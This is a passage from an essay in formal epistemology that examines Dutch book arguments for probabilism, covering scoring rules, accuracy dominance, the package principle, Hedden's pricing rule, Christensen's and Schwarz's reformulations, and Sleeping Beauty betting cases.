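So the post is right that larger departures from probability cost more, since they increase both the number of bad purchases and the average loss on them. But a small departure costs very little. Even with an excess of 0.10, the two agents, given the same prices, would have to play more than ten thousand rounds before the gap between their winnings was large enough to distinguish from luck (two standard deviations). If the machine draws the two prices separately, the agent buys both tickets for more than 1 in total, which guarantees a loss, in one round in two hundred. The average loss in those rounds is about 0.03.

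The cost is the same if the credences add up to too little. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 never pays more than 0.90 for the pair, so a machine that only sells can't make a book against it. But whichever ticket wins, the agent makes 0.0025 less than one with credences of 0.45 and 0.55, entirely because it turns down tickets it should have bought. Dutch books draw attention to the bad bets an agent accepts, not to this kind of loss.

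The loss is even smaller when the error is spread over more propositions. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* imagines someone with credence 1/1,001 in each of a thousand propositions, exactly one of which is true. A bettor who bought a ticket on all of them would make about 0.001. If a machine offered all thousand tickets at random prices, the incoherence would cost about half a billionth. The essay uses the example to make a different point, which is that even the exploiting bettor would complete its book less than once in 20,000 attempts if each credence led to the expected bet only 99% of the time, independently of the others. The essay asks what is so irrational about credences like these, and in terms of practical harm, the answer seems to be very little.

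Inaccuracy is a much bigger problem than incoherence. The agent with credences 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent, so no bettor could make a Dutch book against it, but at random prices it loses 0.31 per round if A is false. The incoherent agent gains 0.195 per round in the same case. To improve its results, an agent would usually do better to look for more evidence about A than to check that its credences add up.

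### Other spreads of prices

Real choices don't come with every price equally likely, but the same calculation works for other spreads. Let m(q) be the weight of price q, meaning how likely the price is multiplied by how large the stakes usually are at that price. The average shortfall is then

- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q)·m(q) dq if X is true, from the good tickets the agent refused,
- ∫₀ˣ q·m(q) dq if X is false, from the bad tickets it bought.

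Formulas of this kind are called scoring rules, and they give a credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true. A rule is proper if an agent always expects its own credence to have the lowest penalty, and strictly proper if it expects every other credence to do worse. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) gave a way of comparing forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two options. Levinstein restates Schervish's theorem in terms of the two integrals. The integrals give a proper scoring rule whatever the weights, and a strictly proper one if the weights are positive at practically every price. Apart from a few odd cases, every proper scoring rule comes from some set of weights.

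Suppose the machine offers tickets on X to an agent that has credence p in X but buys as if its credence were x. The agent expects to gain p(x − x²/2) − (1 − p)x²/2 = px − x²/2, which is largest at x = p. Since the agent can't influence the price, buying above its credence only adds tickets on which it expects to lose, and refusing to buy below its credence only gives up tickets on which it expects to gain.

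Equal weights give half the squared error, which is a constant multiple of the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. Levinstein also gives the weights m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which are concentrated near prices of 0 and 1 and produce the logarithmic score, with penalties of −ln x and −ln(1 − x). Weights that peak at 0.5 produce the spherical score, another well-known rule. He thinks the spherical score suits his credence in rain, because his decisions about picnics and baseball tickets depend on whether rain is more likely than not. For the chance that his house will burn down, he wants something closer to the logarithmic score. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't.

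Incoherence may cost an agent nothing if some prices never come up. Suppose no ticket on A ever costs between 0.55 and 0.60, and no ticket on not-A between 0.45 and 0.50. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A then buys exactly the same tickets as an agent with credences of 0.55 and 0.45. This is why Alice lost nothing by being incoherent when the umbrella was her only decision.

### Is there always something better?

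The machine's prices left one incoherent agent worse off than one coherent agent in both cases. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this result generalizes. For every incoherent list of credences, some coherent list has a lower total penalty in every possible case. If a list is coherent, no other list does at least as well in every case.

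They give the example of a forecaster who has credence 0.95 in one event and only 0.55 in a wider event that includes it. With squared error, credences of 0.6 and 0.9 do better however things turn out:

| Case | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| Only the wider event happens | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 |

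The proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's method for constructing Dutch books. The line from (0.6, 0.5) to its nearest coherent point, (0.55, 0.45), meets the line of coherent points at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to either possible case is therefore greater from (0.6, 0.5) than from (0.55, 0.45) by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Half of this is the 0.0025 from before. For other strictly proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure called a Bregman divergence. By this measure too, the nearest coherent point is closer than the incoherent one to every possible case.

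Their theorem covers finitely many propositions and assumes that the total penalty is the sum of a penalty for each one. The rules must be strictly proper and also continuous, which means that a tiny change in a credence can't make the penalty jump. If a rule is proper but not strictly so, the theorem guarantees only a coherent list that never does worse. They left discontinuous rules as an open question. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which a strictly proper rule leads to the same notion of coherence as de Finetti's betting argument. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that similar results hold when the total penalty is not a simple sum.

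Strict propriety matters here. Suppose we measure absolute error instead of squared error, and someone draws a ball from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. In Levinstein's example, an agent with credence 0 in every colour has a total error of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while an agent with credence 1/3 in each has a total error of 4/3. By this measure, the incoherent agent always does better. Philosophers who care about accuracy for its own sake have found it hard to explain why this measure is wrong. On Levinstein's practical approach, it is wrong because no fixed spread of offers produces it.

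He assumes that the agent evaluating the credences is itself coherent, on the grounds that it would otherwise be open to Dutch books. His account would therefore be circular if it were our only argument for probabilism. The comparison with the machine requires fewer assumptions. The incoherent agent does worse whether A is true or false, so we don't have to say how likely A is, though we still need ordinary probabilities for the prices.

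An incoherent agent may also not know which coherent credences to adopt instead. Levinstein reports an objection by Aaron Bronfman that the coherent credences which are sure to do better depend on the scoring rule, and there may be none that do better on every reasonable rule. Suppose the machine offers tickets on A nine times as often as tickets on not-A. Credences of 0.59 and 0.41 now beat 0.6 and 0.5 whether A is true or false, but 0.55 and 0.45 do worse than 0.6 and 0.5 if A is true. So an agent that doesn't know what choices it will face can know that some coherent credences would serve it better without knowing which. Against an exploiting bettor, any coherent credences would protect it from a sure loss.

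### What the comparison takes for granted

The machine's customers buy whenever the price is below their credence. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this Ramsey's Thesis and discusses Brian Hedden's objection to it. Hedden thinks an incoherent agent should weigh the gain by its credence in A and the loss by its credence in not-A. For a ticket on A at price q, the agent would then compare 0.6(1 − q) with 0.5q and buy if q is below about 0.545. It would buy a ticket on not-A if the price is below about 0.455. These two limits add to 1, so the agent would act just like a coherent one, and its incoherence would cost it nothing with either the machine or the exploiting bettor.

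This protects the agent from only some bad choices. Suppose it can choose between 100 for certain and a prize of 95 if A is true and 94 if A is false. If it values the certain sum at 100, it will choose the prize, which it values at 0.6 × 95 + 0.5 × 94 = 104, and end up at least 5 worse off. Pettigrew proves that an agent following Hedden's rule can face a choice like this unless its credences are coherent, or are coherent credences all multiplied by the same positive number below 1. One such choice is enough to cause a loss, but the agent has to be offered exactly the right pair of options, which might never happen if nobody is trying to exploit it.

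Levinstein also assumes that taking the umbrella doesn't affect the rain, that believing in rain doesn't cause it, and that Alice doesn't care what she believes for its own sake. The most important assumption here is that the weights m(q) stay the same whichever credences we evaluate. We could compare 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.55 and 0.45 only because the machine would have offered both agents the same tickets at the same prices. A shopkeeper who charges each customer whatever he thinks that customer will pay breaks this assumption. A customer who changed her credences would also change the prices she faced, and she might then do worse with coherent credences than with incoherent ones.

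## Does exposure to a sure loss show that the beliefs are irrational?

The Dutch book argument could be sound even if an incoherent agent never lost anything by its incoherence, because the argument's sixth premise is that an agent is irrational if it is merely open to a sure loss that other credences would have avoided. *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018) calls this the "exploitability-implies-irrationality" strategy, and philosophers use it against preferences as well as credences. Hájek gives the example of a money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. She starts with tea and pays a small fee each time she swaps her drink for one she prefers. After three swaps she has tea again and has lost three fees.

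### Sure gains as well as sure losses

Incoherent agents can also be offered bets that guarantee them a gain. If the bettor buys the two tickets from the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, instead of selling them, the agent gains 0.10 whether or not A is true. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book always turns the sure loss into a sure gain, and the agent finds the reversed bets just as acceptable because it is equally willing to buy and sell at its fair prices.

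Hájek objected in 2005 that if sure losses are a reason to obey the axioms, sure gains seem to be a reason to violate them, since at fair prices only incoherent agents can have either. The theorem about gains is just as true as the theorem about losses, yet nobody believes that rational agents should be incoherent. A defender of the Dutch book argument therefore has to explain why the losses matter more.

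Hájek's repair is to change which bets the agent accepts. The objection considers only fair bets, but any sensible agent will also accept a bet that is better than fair. Suppose, then, that agents accept every bet that is "fair or favourable", which means that they buy at or below their credence and sell at or above it. The symmetry disappears:

| Bets the agent accepts | Agent | Open to a sure loss? | Open to a sure gain? |
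|---|---|---|---|
| Fair only | incoherent | yes | yes |
| Fair only | coherent | no | no |
| Fair or favourable | incoherent | yes | yes |
| Fair or favourable | coherent | no | yes |

A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A will buy a ticket on A for 0.55 and a ticket on not-A for 0.40. The two tickets cost 0.95 and return 1 whether or not A is true, so the agent is sure to gain 0.05. It can't suffer a sure loss, because every bet it accepts has an expected gain of at least zero by its own credences. So only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, although everyone is open to sure gains.

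The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 could also become coherent without giving up its profit of 0.10. An agent with credences 0.55 and 0.45 would sell the same two tickets for 0.60 and 0.50 and make the same profit. It would miss out only if the bettor refused to deal with coherent agents, which a later section discusses.

This repair doesn't depend on who offers the bets or why, but another way of breaking the symmetry does. Hájek describes a game, based on a proposal of de Finetti's, between an Agent and a Dutchman whose gains are the Agent's losses. The Agent names her credences, the Dutchman sees them and chooses the stakes, and the bets then turn out as well for the Agent as they could. The Dutchman can always set every stake to zero, so the Agent can never win anything. She loses if and only if her credences are incoherent. Her sure gains don't matter in this game because the Dutchman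 would never choose the stakes that produce them. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent whose bets come from a machine or a friend.

### Refusing the second bet

The bettor needs the agent to buy two tickets, but the agent might stop after one. Suppose the agent has paid 0.60 for a ticket on A, and the bettor now offers a ticket on not-A for 0.50.

| Agent's choice | Net if A is true | Net if A is false |
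|---|---|---|
| Keep only the ticket on A | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Buy the ticket on not-A as well | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A myopic agent looks only at the new ticket and buys it. But an agent that looks at its total wealth sees that buying the ticket would guarantee a loss of 0.10. It thinks it paid a fair price for the ticket on A, so it values its current position at zero. It prefers that to a sure loss, so it declines the new ticket and there is no Dutch book.

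Dutch book arguments therefore assume that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values, which Hájek calls the package principle. Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher, among others, have rejected this principle, and Hájek gives two kinds of counterexample. In one, you need a bus ticket and can make two bets. Neither prize would pay for the ticket, but both together would, so the pair is worth much more to you than the two bets separately. In the other, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour, he is less confident about her mood.

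Defenders can't just leave such cases out, because the theorem would then give no book against an agent whose only incoherent credences are about his wife's mood and the election. The trouble gets worse with infinitely many deals. In an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many of them. She does better by taking any given piece, whatever she decides about the rest, but if she takes them all she is expelled. The infinite case doesn't affect the three axioms at issue here, since they require books of at most three bets.

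The package objection applies only to the argument for additivity, because the books against negative credences and against wrong credences in tautologies each use only one ticket.

One reply, from Christensen (2001) in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, is to consider a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values the millionth dollar exactly as much as the first. Such an agent has no special need for any particular sum, such as the price of a bus ticket, so winning one prize can't change the value of another.

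The example of the wife's mood needs a different treatment. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz calls credences "stable" if the agent's fair price for each ticket on a list stays the same whichever earlier tickets it has bought or sold. Your credence that you will buy no bets today is not stable, since buying a ticket on that proposition makes it false. Schwarz applies the Dutch book argument only to stable credences. He then adds the premise that if these must obey the axioms, all credences must, since the axioms are supposed to be general rules of consistency, whatever the subject. He admits that this is a brute-force solution, but he points out that an agent that violates additivity for one pair of propositions will violate it for many others, and its credences in some of these are likely to be stable.

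Neither reply applies to the agent that declined the second ticket. That agent may care only about money, and buying a ticket on A need not change its belief about A. It declines because it can see that the two tickets together will return exactly 1.

This agent still behaves oddly, because which ticket it buys can depend on the order in which they are offered. It values a ticket on A at 0.60, a ticket on not-A at 0.50 and the pair at 1. The ticket on not-A therefore adds only 0.40 if the agent already holds the ticket on A, and the ticket on A adds only 0.50 if it already holds the ticket on not-A. Suppose the bettor offers the ticket on A for 0.55 and the ticket on not-A for 0.45, one at a time. The agent will buy whichever is offered first and refuse the other.

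| Order of the offers | First ticket | Second ticket | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then not-A | worth 0.60, costs 0.55, buys | adds 0.40, costs 0.45, refuses | a bet on A |
| not-A, then A | worth 0.50, costs 0.45, buys | adds 0.50, costs 0.55, refuses | a bet against A |

So the order of the offers determines whether the incoherent agent bets on A or against it, even though the order has nothing to do with A. An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A would buy the ticket on A and refuse the other in either order. The incoherent agent avoids a sure loss by considering its total wealth, but its credences are still incoherent.

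The agent could also avoid the loss only because it was free to refuse a bet. In de Finetti's setup, the agent must accept bets at every price it posts, so it can't refuse the second one. This answers the package objection, but it requires both a bettor and a rule that forces the agent to bet with them. An agent that knew about the rule could also post prices of 0.60 and 0.40 while its credence was still 0.50 rather than 0.40.

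### Hedden's prices

Hedden objects to an earlier step in the argument, the one from credences to prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the expected value of a bet on A by weighting the winning payoff by c(A) and the losing payoff by 1 − c(A). An incoherent agent's credence in not-A may not be 1 − c(A), so this formula can use a number that doesn't represent anything the agent believes. Hedden would use the agent's actual credence in not-A instead. In the last section, the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 used this method to set its limits of about 0.545 and 0.455. These add up to 1, so the bettor makes no profit on the pair.

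Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out how far this defence extends. The price of a ticket on A is now c(A)/(c(A) + c(not-A)), provided the denominator isn't zero, and the agent escapes every Dutch book if and only if these prices obey the axioms. The prices for a proposition and its negation always add up to 1, but with more propositions the prices can still violate the axioms. Suppose an agent considers three cases, exactly one of which is true. It has credence 1/3 in each case, and for any two cases it has credence 1/2 that one of them is true. It will then pay (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40 for a ticket on any single case. A bettor can sell it all three tickets for 1.20, and together they will return 1 whichever case is true.

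In another of their examples, an agent has much stranger credences: −1/3, 2/3 and −1 in the three cases, and −3 in the tautology that one of them is true. With suitable credences in the pairs, its prices for the three cases are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and no bettor can guarantee that it loses. So if Hedden is right about prices, a Dutch book can't show that negative credences are irrational, though Wroński and Godziszewski allow that they might be irrational for some other reason.

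Pettigrew isn't convinced that Hedden's prices are always right. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that tomorrow will be dry, but Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, the losing case has no weight for either of them, so both should pay up to 100 for a ticket that returns 100 if it rains. Surely Dima may refuse to pay 99. Yet the usual rule also sets bad prices in some cases. Someone with credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation would have to pay 98 for a bet that returns 100 if the proposition is true, although she is just as confident that she will lose the 98.

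Pettigrew's first suggestion is that incoherent agents may follow either rule. He would count credences as irrational if they even *permit* choices that together guarantee a loss. The Dutch book argument then succeeds again, but only because the sixth premise is now stricter. An incoherent agent that always used Hedden's prices could reply that it never took the bets and never intended to.

Hedden's rule can also require incompatible choices. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but also 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. He must pay 4 for either a ticket that returns 10 if it rains or one that returns 10 if it doesn't. If he uses his first two credences, he expects to gain 2 from the ticket on rain and nothing from the other. If he uses the four finer credences, the expected gains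 are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that such a rule should only permit choices, not require them. Hedden concludes that the man's credences are irrational, which gives an argument against some incoherent credences that doesn't involve a sure loss.

Pettigrew's second answer accepts Hedden's rule and does without Dutch books. The last section described a choice between 100 for certain and a prize of 95 or 94, in which the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 picks the prize and ends up worse off whatever happens. Pettigrew's proof contains a recipe for such choices. It uses two ways of dividing up the possibilities for which the agent's credences have different totals. Here, the credences in A and not-A add up to 1.1, while the credence in the undivided "A or not-A" is 1. Now offer the agent these two prizes:

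| Prize | If A is true | If A is false | Agent's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1 × 1.09 = 1.09 |
| Second | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.6 × 1.01 + 0.5 × 1.02 = 1.116 |

The agent chooses the second prize and does worse in both cases. The second prize has to pay slightly different amounts in the two cases. If it paid 1.01 in both, the agent could use its credence in "A or not-A" to value the prize at 1.01 and choose correctly.

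This argument does not cover one kind of incoherent agent. An agent whose credences are all 0.9 times those of a coherent agent makes the same choices as that agent on Hedden's rule, so no pair of prizes can expose its incoherence. Pettigrew therefore goes back to the usual rule, but only for bets where the agent has credence 0 in losing, as Dima does. The agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology then sells a ticket on it for 0.90 and pays out 1. Wroński and Godziszewski would call this a matter of convention, since we could just as well have chosen 2 as the credence for tautologies. Pettigrew replies in effect that 1 stands for the highest possible credence, so an agent at 0.9 is less sure of a tautology than it could be.

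The choice between two prizes doesn't require anyone to assemble a set of bets or know the agent's credences. Because the agent chooses only once, it also can't avoid the problem by considering its total wealth. The agent still has to be offered the choice, but the prizes could come from anywhere. Pettigrew's criticism is that an agent guided by these credences should choose the worse prize.

An agent could protect itself from these choices too by dividing its credences of 0.6 and 0.5 by 1.1 before every decision. It would then value the second prize at about 1.015 and take the first. But Zollman and Dorst's point about posted prices also applies here. If the agent rescales its credences every time it acts, the rescaled numbers, about 0.545 and 0.455, are its real credences. So the agent either uses its incoherent credences in some decisions, where they can hurt it, or doesn't really have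 them.

This reply assumes that credences are whatever guides an agent's choices. Christensen thinks credences do more than guide choices. For example, we explain a film character's growing fear by his growing confidence that there is a stranger in his house, and a friend's sadness by her low confidence that she will get a job. If an agent's fears and further inferences matched a credence of 0.6 while its bets matched 0.545, it would be hard to insist that only 0.545 was a real credence. Nobody could then detect the agent's incoherence by offering it bets.

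### A fault in the beliefs, or only in the betting?

Probabilists want to show that incoherent credences are irrational *as beliefs*, and losing money seems to be the wrong kind of evidence. Hájek repeats an example of Christensen's in which the Bayesian Thought Police torture anyone who violates the probability axioms. Obeying the axioms would then be wise, but that would be no evidence that they are a good standard for belief. Hájek also points out that a merely possible harm is a weak reason to do anything. You can die a painful death in Venice only if you go there, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A sure loss can also be better than a likely one, since losing a penny for certain is better than taking a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

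Many defenders treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency in how a person values bets. They often start from Ramsey's remark that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choices "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ramsey called this absurd, and mentioned the Dutch book only afterwards. Skyrms takes the laws of probability to be conditions for giving a bet the same value however we describe it.

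Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, presents the bettor as a character in a drama. The real fault is that the agent gives "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency. The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 does this with the ticket on A. Described as a ticket on A, it is worth 0.60 to the agent. But holding it has the same effect as having 1 in cash and owing someone a ticket on not-A:

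| What the agent holds | If A is true | If A is false | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket on A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 in cash, minus a ticket on not-A | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |

Suppose an agent will buy one bet for 0.60 and sell another with the same payoff for 0.50. A bettor can sell the agent the first bet, buy the second, and keep the 0.10 difference. Even if no bettor ever turns up, the agent still puts different prices on bets with the same payoff.

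Armendt thinks such an agent's inconsistency is a flaw, even if it is a small one in a complicated situation, or if someone offers a large enough reward to make it worthwhile. He doesn't claim that the agent is crazy. He also thinks it is hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue that inconsistency is a flaw.

His reading answers the complaint that no such bettors exist, but not the package objection, which Armendt singles out as an important remaining criticism. The second row of the table adds separate values for the cash and the debt. An agent that rejects the package principle could value the combination at 0.60 and deny that it has two prices. Hájek adds that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being the same, so the agent might just have failed to notice the equivalence. He concedes that an ideally rational agent wouldn't make that mistake.

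Christensen has a different objection to this reading. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, he considers someone who is more confident in P than in "P or Q". Surely the trouble lies in this person's beliefs about P and Q, not in how he values bets. A being with beliefs but no preferences would make the same mistake if it were more confident in P than in "P or Q", even though it would have no valuations that could conflict.

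A defender might reply that a belief consists partly of preferences, so nobody could have credence 0.6 in A without being willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket on it. Christensen thinks this proves too much. If a belief can't exist without its usual effects, then a strong belief in P can't exist without a strong belief in "P or Q", which is one of those effects. Incoherence would then be impossible, and telling people to avoid it would be pointless. But if we admit that someone can strongly believe P without strongly believing "P or Q", we have no good reason to deny that someone can also have a credence without the usual preference.

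Howson and Urbach argue that the inconsistency lies in the agent's opinions about odds. They hold that someone with credence 0.6 in A implicitly claims that 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket on A, whether or not she would ever bet. If she also claims that 0.50 is a fair price for a ticket on not-A, she contradicts herself, because fair prices for the two must add up to 1. Christensen replies that people can have a credence without making any claim about odds, so she need not contradict herself. Howson and Urbach's argument also relies on the package principle, applied to fairness, because it assumes that two bets that are each fair are also fair together.

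Christensen proposes that credences *justify* certain prices. A credence of 2/3 in P "sanctions as fair" a bet that wins 1 if P is true and loses 2 if it is false. The agent need not make the bet or have any opinion about it. But if a set of credences sanctions odds that would guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and he infers that something is also wrong with the credences.

Maher criticized this argument in two ways, as Christensen reports. First, Christensen had said that a credence sanctions the bet only "other things being equal", without explaining what this covers. The agent might be afraid of risk, or need money for the bus. If the odds are bad because other things aren't equal, the fault may not be in the credences. In response, Christensen introduced his simple agents, who care only about money and value every dollar equally, so the qualification raises no problem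 for them. No such people exist, but Christensen thinks the same beliefs would have the same fault in anyone. The fault is just easy to see in simple agents because their values are so simple.

Maher's second criticism is harder to answer. He argued that the proposal needs another premise, that if an agent's beliefs sanction two bets as fair, they also sanction the two together. Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. These credences sanction selling a ticket that pays 1 if P for 1/3, and selling a ticket that pays 1 if not-P for 1/3. An agent who sells both collects about 0.67 and has to pay out 1. But perhaps its beliefs sanction only the separate sales. We can't reply that its credences ought to add up to 1, because the argument is supposed to prove this.

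Christensen denies that his argument needs Maher's premise, but accepts that it relies on an intuition about how beliefs should fit together. He thinks this intuition would appeal to people who had no view on whether probabilities add. It may well, but the argument will then persuade only those who already think that separately fair bets must be fair together, at least for simple agents. According to Hájek, Susan Vineberg finds "sanctioning as fair" vague and argues that the ways of making it precise reintroduce preferences. Maher also criticized a later version of the argument.

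Schwarz accepts that the argument involves money and preferences, but moves them into someone else. For any incoherent agent, he says, there could be a double with exactly the same credences and very simple desires. Whenever somebody offers the double a bet, she cares only about the money she will make on that bet, and she always chooses the option with the highest expected value. We can also suppose that somebody offers her the bets in the Dutch book. Leaving aside his extra premise about unstable credences, the argument then runs as follows:

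1. If the original agent's beliefs are rational, so are the double's, because the rationality of a belief doesn't depend on what its owner wants or on which bets she is about to meet.
2. The double makes choices that add up to a sure loss, which she could have avoided, and this is irrational.
3. Irrational choices come from irrational beliefs, from irrational desires, or from failing to choose what has the highest expected value.
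4. The double's desires are peculiar but not irrational, and she always chooses what has the highest expected value.

So the double's beliefs must be irrational, and the original agent has the same beliefs. It also doesn't matter that there are few "sneaky Dutchmen" about, as David Lewis put it, because only the double has to meet one.

Schwarz has some reservations about the second step. The double doesn't care about her total wealth, so if she makes two purchases that she wanted and ends up 0.10 poorer, it isn't clear that she has done badly by her own standards. If she did care about the total, the loss would clearly be a failure, but she would then have a reason to refuse the second ticket and so avoid the loss.

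The difficulty arises only for additivity, because a Dutch book against a wrong credence in a tautology is a single bet, and the double loses on the one transaction she cares about. For additivity, Schwarz could borrow Pettigrew's pair of prizes. If the double has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 and calculates expected values as Hedden recommends, she picks the worse prize in a single choice. This combined argument uses neither a set of bets nor the package principle, and it makes a stronger case than either argument alone, but it depends on Hedden's way of calculating being the right one for an incoherent agent.

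Schwarz's original version also requires the bettor's credence in A to stay at 0.6 when somebody offers her a bet on A. This requirement comes from her part in the double's story. He notes that the offer itself might change her credence, and he stipulates that it doesn't. The stipulation is harmless if the offers come at random, but someone who chose to offer this particular bet may have had a reason for choosing it.

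## Should an agent bet at its own probabilities when someone else picked the bet?

Suppose a friend has seen how a fair coin landed and you haven't, so your credence in heads is still 0.5. You offer to buy or sell, at 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and you let her choose which. She will buy after heads and sell after tails, so you lose 0.50 either way, even though your credences are coherent.

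Dutch book arguments exclude this friend by requiring that the bettor have no evidence the agent lacks. But an agent usually can't check whether the other party meets this requirement, so it has to work out what an offer might mean.

You would have been safe if you had let your friend speak first. If she asks to buy at 0.50, you can infer that the coin landed heads, so your credence rises to 1 and you won't sell for less than that. If she asks to sell, your credence falls to 0 and you won't pay anything. In both cases you could still trade at your credence, but that credence depends on her request, so no single price posted in advance is safe for both.

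The Dutch book argument's first premise is that an agent will buy or sell bets at its own credence. The premise is therefore false of anyone who suspects that the other party knows more. The same problem affects the old betting procedure in which Mr B names a rate without knowing whether Ms A will buy or sell. If she has already seen the football result, her choice will reveal it to him only after he can no longer change the rate.

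### Beauty's Monday bet

An offer can be informative even if nobody has seen the coin. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle that Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep, and if the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. A drug makes her forget the Monday awakening, so she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

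Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, argued for a credence of 1/3 in heads with a Dutch book against halfers. He also described a book against thirders to show what a bettor must not do. Conitzer (2015) retells it in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday, the bettor sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands heads. On Monday, the bettor sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 if the coin landed tails. Both prices look fair to a thirder, since her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and her credence in tails is 2/3 when she wakes.

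| Coin | Sunday ticket | Monday ticket | Beauty's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +15 | −20 | −5 |
| Tails | −15 | +10 | −5 |

This works only if the second offer comes only on Monday. A bettor who couldn't tell the days apart would sell her the second ticket twice after tails, and she would end up 5 ahead. And if Beauty knows that the bettor makes this offer only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. The Monday awakening happens whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in tails drops to 1/2. The ticket is then worth 15 to her, and she won't pay 20 for it.

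No part of the process that produces the offers may use information that Beauty lacks. Conitzer credits Hitchcock with the point that the book would be just as unfair if the bettor didn't know the day but somebody else stopped the bettor from making the offer on Tuesdays.

In Hitchcock's book against halfers, the bettor needs no information that Beauty lacks. On Sunday, the bettor sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. Every time she wakes, the bettor sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 on heads. After heads she wakes once, so she has paid 25 and gets back 20. After tails she wakes twice, so she has paid 35 and gets back 30. The bettor could take the same drug and sleep through the same hours. Beauty learns nothing from the offers, because they come at every awakening. The bettor could therefore tell her the whole plan in advance, and each ticket would still look fair to her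 if she valued it on its own at credence 1/2. Conitzer takes this as the strongest sign that such a loss reflects some irrationality.

Telling the agent the plan is also a useful test for other books. The agent with credences 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A learns nothing about A when it hears that a bettor chose two tickets to fit its credences. If it is myopic, it will still buy both. By contrast, the friend who looked at the coin couldn't reveal her plan without losing her profit.

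Passing this test may still not show that the agent's credences are wrong. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb describe a bet on heads that an agent should refuse at any odds, although its credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin lands tails, the agent is offered the bet with real money. If it lands heads, the agent is offered the same bet, but both parties' notes have been swapped for worthless forgeries that neither can detect. The agent learns nothing about the coin from the offer, since it gets one either way. It should refuse because it can only lose real money or win forged money.

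They think a halfer is in a similar position. The Tuesday bet on heads exists only if the coin landed tails, so it always loses. Beauty can't distinguish it from the Monday bet, so she should refuse both while keeping her credence of 1/2. Conitzer reports another reason to refuse. If Beauty assumes she will make the same choice whenever she wakes, buying the ticket gains her 10 after heads but loses her 20 after tails.

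Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they also have doubts about Hitchcock's Dutch book and propose a different one for the same conclusion. The right to refuse bets doesn't settle the question either. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, has Beauty accept only bets that she expects would grow her wealth if repeated many times. He proves that this rule protects a thirder from Dutch books, but not a halfer who applies it to each bet separately.

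Whoever is right about Beauty, the forged notes show that an agent sometimes shouldn't bet at its credence, even after updating on the offer. If the size of the bet depends on the outcome, the agent has to adjust its price for that, whether or not it learns anything from the offer.

### The dealer's two prices

Most people who want to trade don't know the answer in advance, but some do. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out what a stock exchange dealer should charge when it can't tell the two groups apart. In their model, customers arrive one at a time and may buy one share, sell one share or leave. Informed customers know something about the share's value, and the others trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. Competition between dealers drives the expected profit on each trade to zero.

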